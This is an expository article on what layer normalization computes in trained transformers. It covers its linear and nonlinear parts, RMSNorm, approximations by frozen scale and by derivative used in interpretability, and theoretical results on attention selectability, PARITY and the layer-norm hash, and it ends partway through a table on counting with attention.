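# What LayerNorm computes in trained transformers beyond rescaling

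## What LayerNorm computes and which part of it is nonlinear

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) is a neural network operation that subtracts a vector's mean from every entry, divides by the standard deviation of the entries, and then applies a learned multiplier and a learned offset to each one. Nearly all large language models use it or a close variant, typically dozens of times for every word they process.

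*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) proposed the operation to shorten training. Batch normalization, an earlier method, standardizes each neuron's input with a mean and variance taken over a batch of training examples, so it depends on the batch size. It also fits poorly with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time with the same weights, because each time step needs its own statistics and a test sequence may be longer than any in training. Layer normalization instead takes the mean and variance over the neurons of one layer for a single example. In a recurrent network, the inputs to the neurons tend to grow or shrink at each step until the training signal explodes or vanishes, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the size of these inputs stable.

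All of this concerns training. What LayerNorm does in a trained model is a separate question, and it matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute.

### The transformer around it

Most of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and every layer adds its output to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers say that a layer "reads" its input from the stream and "writes" its output to it.

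Transformers alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each has several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. MLP layers work on each token separately. They multiply its vector by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, or neuron, and multiply by a second matrix to get back to the stream's dimensions.

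After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over positions. The loss at a single position is 0.69 if that probability is one half and 2.30 if it is one tenth. To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and then measure the change in the logits or the loss.

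The first transformers normalized the stream after each addition. Writing F for an attention or MLP layer, the update was x ← LayerNorm(x + F(x)), now called post-norm. In the pre-norm layout, the update is x ← x + F(LayerNorm(x)), with one final LayerNorm before the unembedding. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that post-norm models start out with large gradients near the output, so they need a warm-up phase in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models performed about as well without warm-up. Pre-norm is now the standard layout, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), and everything below assumes it. Under pre-norm, LayerNorm acts only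 on the copy of the stream that a layer reads, so the length of the stream itself can grow from layer to layer.

### Four steps, one of them nonlinear

For a vector x with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula is

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / √(σ² + ε) + b

Here **1** is the vector (1, 1, ..., 1), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each LayerNorm has its own learned gain vector g and bias vector b, which stay fixed after training. The small constant ε, by default 0.00001 in PyTorch, prevents division by zero. The model computes the denominator √(σ² + ε), called the scale, separately for each token.

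Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, breaks the formula into four steps. Take x = (10, 4, 2, −4), and ignore ε.

1. **Project out the all-ones direction.** The mean is 3, and subtracting it leaves (7, 1, −1, −7). This is the same as multiplying x by the fixed matrix M = I − **11**ᵀ/d, which deletes whatever part of x points along (1, 1, 1, 1) and keeps the rest.
2. **Divide by the scale.** The squares of the centred entries add up to 100, their average is 25, and the scale is 5. Division gives (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4).
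3. **Multiply by the gain.** With g = (1, 2, 0.5, 1) the vector becomes (1.4, 0.4, −0.1, −1.4).
4. **Add the bias.** With b = (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0) the output is (1.4, 0.5, 0, −1.4).

The vector after step 2 has length 2, the square root of its four dimensions. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) explains why this holds in general. The length of the centred vector is always √d times σ, so dividing by σ leaves √d. Every token's vector therefore lies on a sphere of radius √d within the hyperplane of zero-mean vectors, or slightly inside that sphere when ε is included. The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias shifts it.

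LayerNorm removes the input's mean and its centred length, so the vectors (20, 8, 4, −8) and (110, 104, 102, 96) produce the same output as x. The residual stream still contains both quantities, but every later layer also receives the stream through its own LayerNorm.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are linear apart from the constant that the bias adds. Step 2 is nonlinear, because doubling its input leaves its output unchanged, whereas a linear map would double the output. Step 2 also doesn't treat the parts of a sum separately. Suppose an attention head adds (12, −12, −12, 12) to x. This vector has zero mean and is orthogonal to the centred x, so it neither reinforces nor cancels the existing content. But the centred sum is (19, −11, −13, 5), and its scale is 13. The old content (7, 1, −1, −7) now reaches the next layer as roughly (0.54, 0.08, −0.08, −0.54), 38 percent of its former size. How much a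 small write changes the output depends on the derivative of step 2.

### RMSNorm

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the first step. Their variant, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the raw entries:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean of the xᵢ² + ε)

They hypothesized that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling, not the recentring, and they measured running times 7 to 64 percent shorter with RMSNorm across several models. For the vector above, the mean square is 34 and the scale is 5.83, so RMSNorm gives (1.71, 0.69, 0.34, −0.69) before the gain is applied. This output again has length 2, but it points in the same direction as x. The mean square always equals μ² + σ² (here 9 + 25), so the two norms agree if and only if the mean is zero.

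In 2023, language models were still divided between LayerNorm and RMSNorm. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) lists GPT-2, GPT-J and the Pythia models as using LayerNorm, and Llama 2 and 3 as using RMSNorm. Since then, most language models have adopted RMSNorm, which takes less compute. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families among the open-weight models that use it. Classical vision transformers keep LayerNorm. Diffusion transformers, which generate images, keep an adaptive form of LayerNorm on the main path, though Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also apply RMSNorm to their queries and keys. Results about GPT-2 therefore come from a model that subtracts the mean, a step that most current language models lack and whose importance is in dispute.

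### What the neighbouring weights can absorb

Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one. Elhage and colleagues used this fact to move everything in LayerNorm except the division into the adjacent weight matrices without changing the model's output.

The gain and bias move forward, into the matrix that reads the normalized vector. This matrix may produce queries, keys, values, MLP neurons or logits. Call it W, call its own bias c, and let n be the row vector that comes out of step 2. Then

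(n ⊙ g + b)W + c = n(diag(g)W) + (bW + c)

where diag(g) is the matrix with the gain on its diagonal. Replace W with diag(g)W and c with bW + c, and the norm no longer needs a gain or a bias.

Mean subtraction can be merged into the matrices that write to the stream. *GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on compressing vision transformers, does this by multiplying the embeddings, and the output matrix and output bias of each attention and MLP layer, by M. Every write then has zero mean, so their sum, the stream, does too. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, proved that the modified model computes the same function. Adding any multiple of **1** to a vector leaves its LayerNorm unchanged, so removing the mean doesn't change the normalised input to any layer. On zero-mean vectors, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same. Merging M into the matrices that read from the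 stream instead would correct the numerator of the formula but not the scale, which also depends on the centred vector.

The equivalence holds in real models. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that traces the input of each LayerNorm back to the linear layers that produced it. Every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, ViT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT could be converted to RMSNorm. In the language models they timed, inference ran about 2 to 12 percent faster with identical outputs. The direct conversion fails where a nonlinear function or a concatenation sits between the last linear layer and the norm. Dropout, which randomly zeroes activations, also breaks the exact match, but only during training.

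The remaining operation is √d · x/‖x‖, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a method for shrinking language models, uses the fact that rotating the vector, normalizing it and rotating it back gives the same result as normalizing it directly. The division therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If LayerNorm treats particular coordinates differently, that is due to the all-ones direction or the gain, both of which the weights can absorb.

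The division cannot be folded into the weights, because the scale varies from token to token while the weights are fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe the division as a variable reweighting of the paths that run through the norm. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has two norms in each of its 48 layers and one at the end, so all of LayerNorm's nonlinearity in that model comes from dividing by only 97 positive numbers per token.

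Batch normalization, by contrast, is linear once training ends. Its statistics change from batch to batch during training, but *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains that the means and variances are then fixed, which makes the whole operation a single linear transform of each activation. An analyst can therefore merge it into the adjacent weights. Gupta and colleagues compare the number of statistics with the number of learned parameters. Batch normalization has 2d statistics, a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and 2d learned parameters, which are enough to undo the standardization if the network is better off without it. LayerNorm computes two new statistics for every vector, and no fixed set of parameters can restore them all. Ba and colleagues noted in 2016 that batch normalization with expected statistics only rewrites the original network in other parameters, while LayerNorm is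 "not a re-parameterization of the original neural network".

### Three views of the division

Researchers disagree about how much a trained model does with that one number per token. One view is that it does very little, and that the step is close to linear in practice. Interpretability researchers routinely rely on this when they freeze the scale, holding it at its recorded value while changing the input to the norm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, went further and fine-tuned GPT-2 models until every division was by a constant, with a small increase in loss. A second view is that normalization adds to what a model can compute. Brody and colleagues argue that it helps attention weigh all tokens equally when that is useful and single out any one of them when it is not, though they expect the benefit mainly in small models.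 A third view is that trained models use the division to control the strength of other signals. A neuron whose output raises the scale shrinks everything else the next layer reads, so it could make the model less confident without favouring any particular token. Baroni and colleagues report that GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which seem to work this way, are inactive once LayerNorm is removed. Each view may be partly right, since a scale that is nearly constant for most tokens may still be decisive for a few. The views conflict over whether subtracting the mean matters, how much error freezing the scale introduces, and what a model loses when the division is removed.

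## The case that LayerNorm is nearly linear in practice

Elhage and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their 2021 method for analysing transformers because it would have added a fair amount of complexity and, "up to a variable scaling", it merges into the neighbouring weights anyway. Their method expands a model without MLP layers into a sum of paths, each a chain of matrix multiplications from a token to the logits. Dividing a vector by a number before a matrix multiplication gives the same result as dividing afterwards, so the division can move to the end of the chain, where it only changes how much the path counts. They noted that paths through different norms are scaled differently, which makes their importance hard to compare. They also expected that LayerNorm could be replaced with batch normalization, which folds into the weights completely. On this view, LayerNorm's division complicates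 the analysis but isn't a real part of what the model computes.

Neel Nanda, one of the co-authors, gave the most explicit defence in *Attribution Patching* (2023). The post describes a faster way to approximate activation patching, an experiment with two prompts that differ in one detail. The first might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". The second replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer is "John". The researcher copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how much the output changes. Each copied activation requires a separate run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the results together by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for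 patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The estimate is accurate only if the model responds roughly linearly across the whole change, so Nanda examines the transformer's nonlinear parts. Nanda calls LayerNorm's division "particularly thorny" but also "almost linear". In tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for single heads and most layer outputs, but bad for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole. Nanda attributes much of the error in the residual stream to LayerNorm and suggests treating the scale as a constant. That is principled if the model doesn't use the division to compute anything, but Nanda left open whether models do.

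Freezing the scale is still common practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mapped how interpretable features influence one another in an 18-layer model and in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP layers with a trained substitute made of these features, corrected its errors on the prompt under study, and froze the attention weights and the scales at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the outputs match the original model's exactly on that one prompt.

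The match holds only for the original input. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. They therefore tested the map by altering features in the original model, and the effects mostly followed it. But this tests the frozen scales together with the frozen attention weights and the substitute layers, so it doesn't show how accurate the frozen scales are on their own. More recently, *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to a diffusion transformer, recomputing each mean but keeping the old denominator, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) held the scale constant while computing gradients in language models.

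### The derivative

Nanda's "almost linear" is a statement about LayerNorm's derivative, which takes only a few lines to work out. Write u for the centred input Mx, and ignore ε. The output before the gain and bias is n = u/σ, with σ² = ‖u‖²/d. Now add a small vector δ to x. The numerator changes by Mδ, and the scale changes by (u·δ)/(dσ). By the quotient rule, the output changes by

Mδ/σ − u(u·δ)/(dσ³)

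Since dσ² = ‖u‖², the matrix that turns δ into the change in the output is

J = (1/σ) (I − **11**ᵀ/d − uuᵀ/‖u‖²)

The gain multiplies the rows of this matrix, and the bias drops out. For RMSNorm, the matrix has no all-ones term, and x replaces u. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) derives the RMSNorm version, leaving out the constant √d.

The two terms after I are projections, and each removes one direction. The first is the all-ones direction, which mean subtraction removes. The second is u, the direction of the centred input. A small step along u changes the vector's length, and the division cancels that change. With ε included, the cancellation is very close but not exact. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) bounds the difference. For the vector (10, 4, 2, −4) from the worked example, with a gain of one everywhere, doubling the input moves the output by at most 0.0000003,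 while the output has length 2.

LayerNorm's derivative removes two directions and scales every other direction by 1/σ, as a linear layer could. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the derivative scales 766 of them equally.

### Two linear approximations that give different answers

Linearizing LayerNorm can mean either using its derivative J or freezing its scale, which replaces the norm with the fixed matrix M/σ. The two agree for changes orthogonal to u, but the derivative removes changes along u, while the frozen scale passes them on in full.

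Losing even a single direction matters here because the input x lies entirely in the two directions that J deletes. Any x is the sum of its mean times **1** and its centred part u, so Jx is zero, but applying the frozen matrix M/σ to x gives exactly n.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, encountered this consequence while studying a popular way to explain predictions, which multiplies each input by its gradient and treats the product as that input's share of the output. The shares should add up to the output. Ali and colleagues proved that propagating them back through a LayerNorm multiplies their total by ε/(σ² + ε). With a scale σ of 5 and PyTorch's default ε, about four ten-millionths of the total remains. They called this a "relevance collapse" and fixed it by holding the scale constant during the gradient computation, which is the same frozen scale as before.

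The same difference limits what *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows about linearity. The paper computes a matrix for a given input to Llama 3, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3 while holding the nonlinear factors constant, including those in RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm. This matrix reproduced the model's output to about one part in a million, and the ordinary derivative did not. The agreement holds by construction. Each input has its own matrix, and the test doesn't show how well that matrix would work for a different input.

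A better test is whether an approximation predicts how the output changes when the input to the norm changes. The table compares the two on four such changes, where n is the old output and m is a vector of the same length perpendicular to n.

| Change to the centred input | Change in scale | True output | Frozen scale | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10% of its length at right angles | +0.5% | 0.995n + 0.0995m | n + 0.1m | n + 0.1m |
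| Add its full length at right angles | +41% | 0.71n + 0.71m | n + m | n + m |
| Remove 10% along its own direction | −10% | n | 0.9n | n |
| Replace it with an equally long vector at right angles | none | m | m | n + m |

The first two rows follow from Pythagoras' theorem. If the added vector is r times as long as the centred input and at right angles to it, the scale grows by a factor of √(1 + r²), which is 1.005 for r = 0.1 and 1.41 for r = 1. When r is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the increase in scale.

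Neither approximation is accurate for every change. If a change only shortens the input, the derivative is right and the frozen scale is 10 percent off. If new content completely replaces the old, the frozen scale is right, but the derivative adds the new content without removing the old. The last row shows the kind of change Nanda made when patching a whole residual stream. Nanda expected such patches to work almost perfectly near the final layer, where little besides the final norm separates the stream from the logits, and was surprised that they failed.

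LayerNorm's share of the failure is less clear than it seemed in 2023. Baroni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary type, using the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small and of a version they had fine-tuned to work without the division. Attribution patching was no more accurate without the division. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Accuracy should have improved if the division were the main problem, so they conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably limit the method.

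*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) got better results by replacing the gradients in attribution patching with modified ones that hold LayerNorm's scale constant. On 100 prompts of the same type, the correlation between the estimated and true effects of GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs rose from 0.006 to 0.956. But *RelP* also changes how gradients pass through the attention weights and activation functions. Given the result of Baroni and colleagues, it would be rash to attribute most of the gain to the LayerNorm rule.

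### Why most small changes are nearly at right angles

The case for near-linearity requires most changes to be like the one in the table's first row. Nanda argues that they are, because two vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles unless something makes them correlated. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. For GPT-2 Small this is 0.036, which puts the angle within about two degrees of 90. The four-dimensional worked example is misleading because two random zero-mean vectors in it have a cosine that is typically about 0.58 in size.

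If the angle between the change and the centred input is θ, the scale grows by a factor of

√(1 + 2r cos θ + r²)

With r = 0.1 and a cosine of ±0.036, the scale rises by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Nanda adds that the residual stream is full of content unrelated to the circuit a researcher is studying. One head's output is then a small, nearly orthogonal addition to a long vector, and the next layer receives it almost as if there were no LayerNorm.

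Trained vectors aren't random, though, and Nanda makes an exception for directions that are significantly correlated. A head that reinforces what the stream already contains could easily have an output with a cosine of 0.5 to the stream. The same 10 percent addition then raises the scale by 5.4 percent, about ten times as much as it would if it were at right angles to the stream.

Small changes to the scale also add up. If a hundred writes are each a tenth as long as the centred input, and orthogonal to it and to one another, their sum is as long as the input. Adding them all raises the scale by 41 percent, though removing any one of them barely changes it. An analyst who freezes the scale may therefore estimate each head's effect well but misjudge the combined effect of the group.

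Even a 0.5 percent error in the scale can make an attribution wrong, because it applies to everything already in the stream, and the effect under study may itself be small. Suppose a head adds 0.05 to a logit of 10. If its output also raises the final scale by 0.5 percent, the logit loses about 0.05 again, and the head's true effect is close to zero. A frozen-scale estimate would still give 0.05. This may partly explain why Baroni and colleagues found that frozen-scale estimates of heads' effects in GPT-2 Small were off by about half the size of the true effects.

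### Evidence from trained models

How stable the scale must be depends on how the next layer uses it. In models trained on addition, *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) reports that vector lengths stayed within 20 percent either way in 90 percent of cases. Artificially changing the lengths by around 10 percent made an attention circuit break down about 1 percent of the time. Errors of the size in the table's third row were therefore usually harmless there, but arithmetic is a narrow task and language models handle far more varied input. In GPT-2 Small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that heads that take over after an ablation kept 81 percent of their increase when the scales were frozen.

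A study of syntax gives the cleanest comparison between the stream and its normalized copy. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple models that read a property off a network's internal vectors. Each probe is a linear map, trained so that the squared distance between two words' mapped vectors approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. The probe then reconstructs the tree by linking words that lie close together, and its score is the share of true links it recovers.

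A probe of this kind, like the model's own weights, can absorb every step of LayerNorm except the division. Any difference between a probe on the raw stream and one on the normalized stream must therefore come from the division or from training noise.

Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes on GPT-2 scored almost the same on the raw stream as on the normalized stream, with best scores of 0.7755 and 0.7741. Averaged over all the points in the model where they trained probes, normalizing lowered the score by 0.005. Differences larger than 0.015 appeared only at the deepest points, where the raw vectors grow sharply. Because they trained a single probe at each point, they couldn't measure how much scores vary between training runs, and the gap between the two best scores may be noise.

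The result partly supports the linear view, because for most of GPT-2's depth, dividing by the scale doesn't change how much syntax a linear map can find. It doesn't show that GPT-2's layers would compute the same thing without the division, because Vigneaux and colleagues trained a fresh probe for each version of the stream, while GPT-2's own weights stay the same when the scale changes. The scale could also carry a signal about something other than syntax, such as how confident the model should be, without affecting these scores.

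### What the argument needs

The changes have to be small compared with the residual stream, and being at right angles to it is not enough. The attention head in the earlier worked example wrote a vector exactly at right angles to the centred input, but 2.4 times as long, which raised the scale from 5 to 13. Replacing the whole stream or removing many components at once can cause similarly large changes, even in a model where each head and neuron contributes modestly.

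The argument also assumes that no component of the model has learned to control the norm. Given the geometry, a vector is unlikely to change the scale much by accident, but training can produce vectors of any direction and length that lower the loss, including long vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2's confidence neurons appear to write such vectors, which affect the logits almost entirely through the final LayerNorm's scale. When that scale is frozen, these neurons seem to have almost no effect.

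## The case that LayerNorm adds computing power

The near-linear view describes small changes to a long vector, but the argument that LayerNorm adds computing power is about large changes, where dividing by the scale can do things that no fixed matrix can. Some of the evidence is that attention heads can favour tokens after normalization that they could not favour before it. The rest comes from networks whose weights researchers chose by hand to prove that LayerNorm makes some computation possible or more efficient.

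### Keys that no query can select

Brody and colleagues showed that without normalization, some keys cannot get the highest attention score from any query. They use "key" to mean the vector that enters the attention layer, and they merge the head's query and key matrices into the query.

The argument uses the convex hull of a set of points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A key inside the hull of the other keys is a weighted average of them, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest one. Brody and colleagues call such a key unselectable.

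The keys (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are the corners of a diamond, and a fifth key, (0.3, 0.2), lies inside it. For a query (a, b), the highest score among the corners is the larger of |a| and |b|, while the inner key scores 0.3a + 0.2b, which is at most half as much. Rescaling every key to length 1 leaves the corners unchanged and moves the inner key out to (0.83, 0.55). The table gives the scores for the query (3, 2), which points in the same direction as the inner key.

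| Key | Score before rescaling | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | −3 |
| (0, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 1.3 | 3.61 |

The softmax gives the inner key 12 percent of the attention before rescaling and 57 percent after it. A query five times as long would raise the share after rescaling to 95 percent but cut the share before rescaling to 0.02 percent, because a longer query only shifts attention toward whichever key already scores highest.

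Rescaling distinct keys to equal length lets a query select any one of them. Among vectors of equal length, the one with the largest dot product with a given key is that key itself, so a query pointing in its direction always selects it. RMSNorm gives the same guarantee because the division alone makes the lengths equal. Brody and colleagues leave out the gain and bias, but the result holds with both as long as no entry of the gain is zero. The bias adds the same amount to every score, and the query can compensate for the gain.

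To see whether unselectable keys occur in practice, they trained a four-layer GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps, with a residual stream of only 8 dimensions. In a version without the division, 51, 32, 35 and 37 percent of the keys in the four layers were unselectable. With the division, none were. The geometry guarantees that zero in any model with the division, so the informative figures are those from the version without it. In the version with LayerNorm, 22 to 45 percent of the vectors were unselectable just before the norm, so the norm was correcting a real problem in this model. The version with the division also reached a lower loss, but this is weaker evidence, because removing the division also removes its stabilizing effect on training.

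Brody and colleagues concede that the effect fades in large models, because a vector is less likely to fall inside the hull of the others when there are more dimensions. For a rough calculation, suppose 1,024 keys have independent random entries with variance one. In 8 dimensions, a query pointed at one key typically gives it a score of about 8, while the best of the other keys scores about 9. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, the scores are about 768 and 90, so a query could select random keys in a model of that size without normalization.

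The guarantee also assumes that a head can form any query, but each head in a typical transformer works in far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has (64 out of 768 in GPT-2 Small). Such a head receives only a projection of each key, and vectors of equal length can have unequal lengths after projection. For example, with a third coordinate added, the five keys from the example above can all have length 1: (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.93). A head that reads only the first two coordinates still receives the original five keys and can't select the fifth. The zeros in the experiment describe the full 8-dimensional input to each layer, so they don't rule out unselectable keys for a narrower head. Normalizing each head's keys after the projection, as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX do, restores the guarantee.

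A selectable token may still receive little attention in practice. Trained models often send much of their attention to one token regardless of its content, a pattern known as an attention sink, even though LayerNorm has normalized the vectors their attention heads read.

### Amplifying a signal that attention has diluted

One token has little influence on an attention head's average over a long text. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that changing one symbol of an n-symbol input changes a transformer's output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, provided that no step can magnify small differences without limit. Chiang and Cholak (2022) studied what this means for PARITY in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, so changing any one symbol changes the right answer.

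They first built a transformer without LayerNorm that solves PARITY for strings of any length. Let n be the length of the input, including a special start token, and let k be the number of 1s.

1. A head attends equally to every position and obtains two averages, k/n and 1/n.
2. The MLP layer at position i compares i/n with k/n. It writes 1/n if i = k and zero otherwise.
3. In the next layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is a number s, which is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

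When n is even, the magnitude of s is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. With c = 1 and n = 100, s is 0.00015, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.50004. Its loss is therefore almost the same as for random guessing, even though its answer is always right.

LayerNorm removes this weakness. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that erases everything in the vector except s and its negative, leaving (s, −s, 0, ..., 0). The mean is zero and the variance is 2s²/d, so dividing by the standard deviation turns the first entry into √(d/2) or −√(d/2), depending only on the sign of s. Their network has 18 dimensions at this stage, so the entry becomes 3 or −3. If the output layer doubles it, the right answer gets a probability of 99.8 percent, and larger output weights bring that as close to 100 percent as desired. A fixed weight could also multiply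 s by 40,000, but a longer string would need a larger weight, whereas LayerNorm adjusts the multiplier to each input. Mean subtraction has no effect here because the construction stores every number alongside its negative, so the mean is always zero.

The proof requires ε, the small constant under the square root, to be exactly zero. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, notes that LayerNorm is Lipschitz-continuous if and only if ε is positive, so a positive ε limits how much the norm can magnify a difference. With PyTorch's default of 0.00001, the limit is a factor of about 316, so an s of 0.00015 would come out as 0.05 instead of 3. When Chiang and Cholak ran their networks with a positive ε, the loss was lower than without LayerNorm but still rose with string length.

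### The layer-norm hash

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses LayerNorm to cancel the dilution caused by averaging, instead of compensating for it afterwards. Many hand-built transformer algorithms need a count, but a head that attends equally to all positions up to the current one computes a fraction. If three of the first seven tokens are 1s, the head outputs 3/7 at position 7. If the next two tokens are not 1s, it outputs 3/9 at position 9. A later head that matches positions by their count would receive two different values for the same count.

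The remedy is to supply the denominator as well. A head can compute 1/7 at position 7 and 1/9 at position 9 by attending equally to all positions and reading a 1 from the start token and a 0 from every other token. The network then places the two fractions and their negatives in a four-dimensional vector and normalizes it:

- At position 7, (3/7, 1/7, −3/7, −1/7) has mean zero and length √20/7. Dividing by the length gives (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, or (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22).
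- At position 9, (3/9, 1/9, −3/9, −1/9) has length √20/9. Dividing gives the same vector.

This vector is the layer-norm hash of the number 3. (Merrill and Sabharwal normalize to length 1 where ordinary LayerNorm would give length 2, which makes no difference to the argument.) The dot product of the hashes of two numbers q and k is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise. An attention head that uses one hash as its query and the others as keys therefore scores highest wherever the counts match.

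Merrill and Sabharwal use the hash to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one intermediate token for each step of the machine, recording what changed on the tape. To read a tape cell, the transformer must find the last step at which the machine was at that cell. The machine's position is a running count of left and right moves, so LayerNorm can provide this lookup through the hash. With t intermediate tokens providing the sequential computation, a transformer can carry out t steps of any Turing machine. Two papers from 2026 still use the hash. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* applies it to languages with nested structure, and *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* adds a way to do arithmetic on hashed numbers.

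A real model would struggle to tell large neighbouring counts apart by their hashes. The dot product of the hashes of 3 and 4 is 0.997, and that of 30 and 31 is 0.9999994. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms* proves that for different whole numbers up to T, the dot product is at least 1/(4(T² + 1)²) below 1, a margin that shrinks with the fourth power of T. In 32-bit arithmetic, the dot products for neighbouring counts above about 64 round to exactly 1. The proofs avoid this problem by letting the number of digits grow with the input and using an idealized attention that picks the highest score, however small its lead.

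The construction also needs a norm that standard transformers lack. Ordinary pre-norm divides by the scale of the whole residual stream, which depends on everything else in it, so vectors for equal counts would no longer have equal length. A longer key with the wrong count could then get a higher attention score than the right one. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore have each layer select a few coordinates with a linear projection and normalize only those. An image model that normalizes each head's queries and keys contains roughly this kind of division, since it also normalizes after a projection.

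### What LayerNorm changes in formal terms

Theorists disagree more about how important LayerNorm is than about these results. *The Transformer Cookbook* notes that it sometimes complicates a proof and is sometimes essential to it. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses LayerNorm to turn entries of equal magnitude back into exactly 1 and −1. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives every vector equal numbers of 1s and −1s, which LayerNorm leaves unchanged, so its results hold with or without the norm.

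The broadest recent comparison found that LayerNorm adds no computing power. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that receive filler tokens after the input as extra working space. They classified these models by the Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) that can solve the same problems. The classification depends on numerical precision and depth. At a fixed depth, a model with fixed precision matches circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which can't compute parity. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model matches circuits that can also test whether more than a given number of inputs are on, and these circuits can compute parity. Width and the type of attention make no difference, given enough memory per token to tell positions apart. Most of the constructions use LayerNorm only if they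 need the hash, and adding it to the others doesn't change the bounds.

Such classifications are coarse because they cover only whether suitable weights exist, not how large those weights must be. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied the required size in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*. Their model is a single attention head that counts the spaces in a text of up to L characters. It has no MLP layer or residual connection, and they round its single output number to the nearest integer. The table shows how large the norm of the model's longest parameter vector must be for a fixed number of dimensions.

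| Where the model normalizes | Length of the longest parameter vector |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | proportional to L |
| After attention, with a learned gain and bias | proportional to L^0.75 |
| After attention, without them | proportional to L^1.5 |
| Before attention, with a learned gain and bias | proportional to L |
| Before attention, without them | no length is enough once L is too large |

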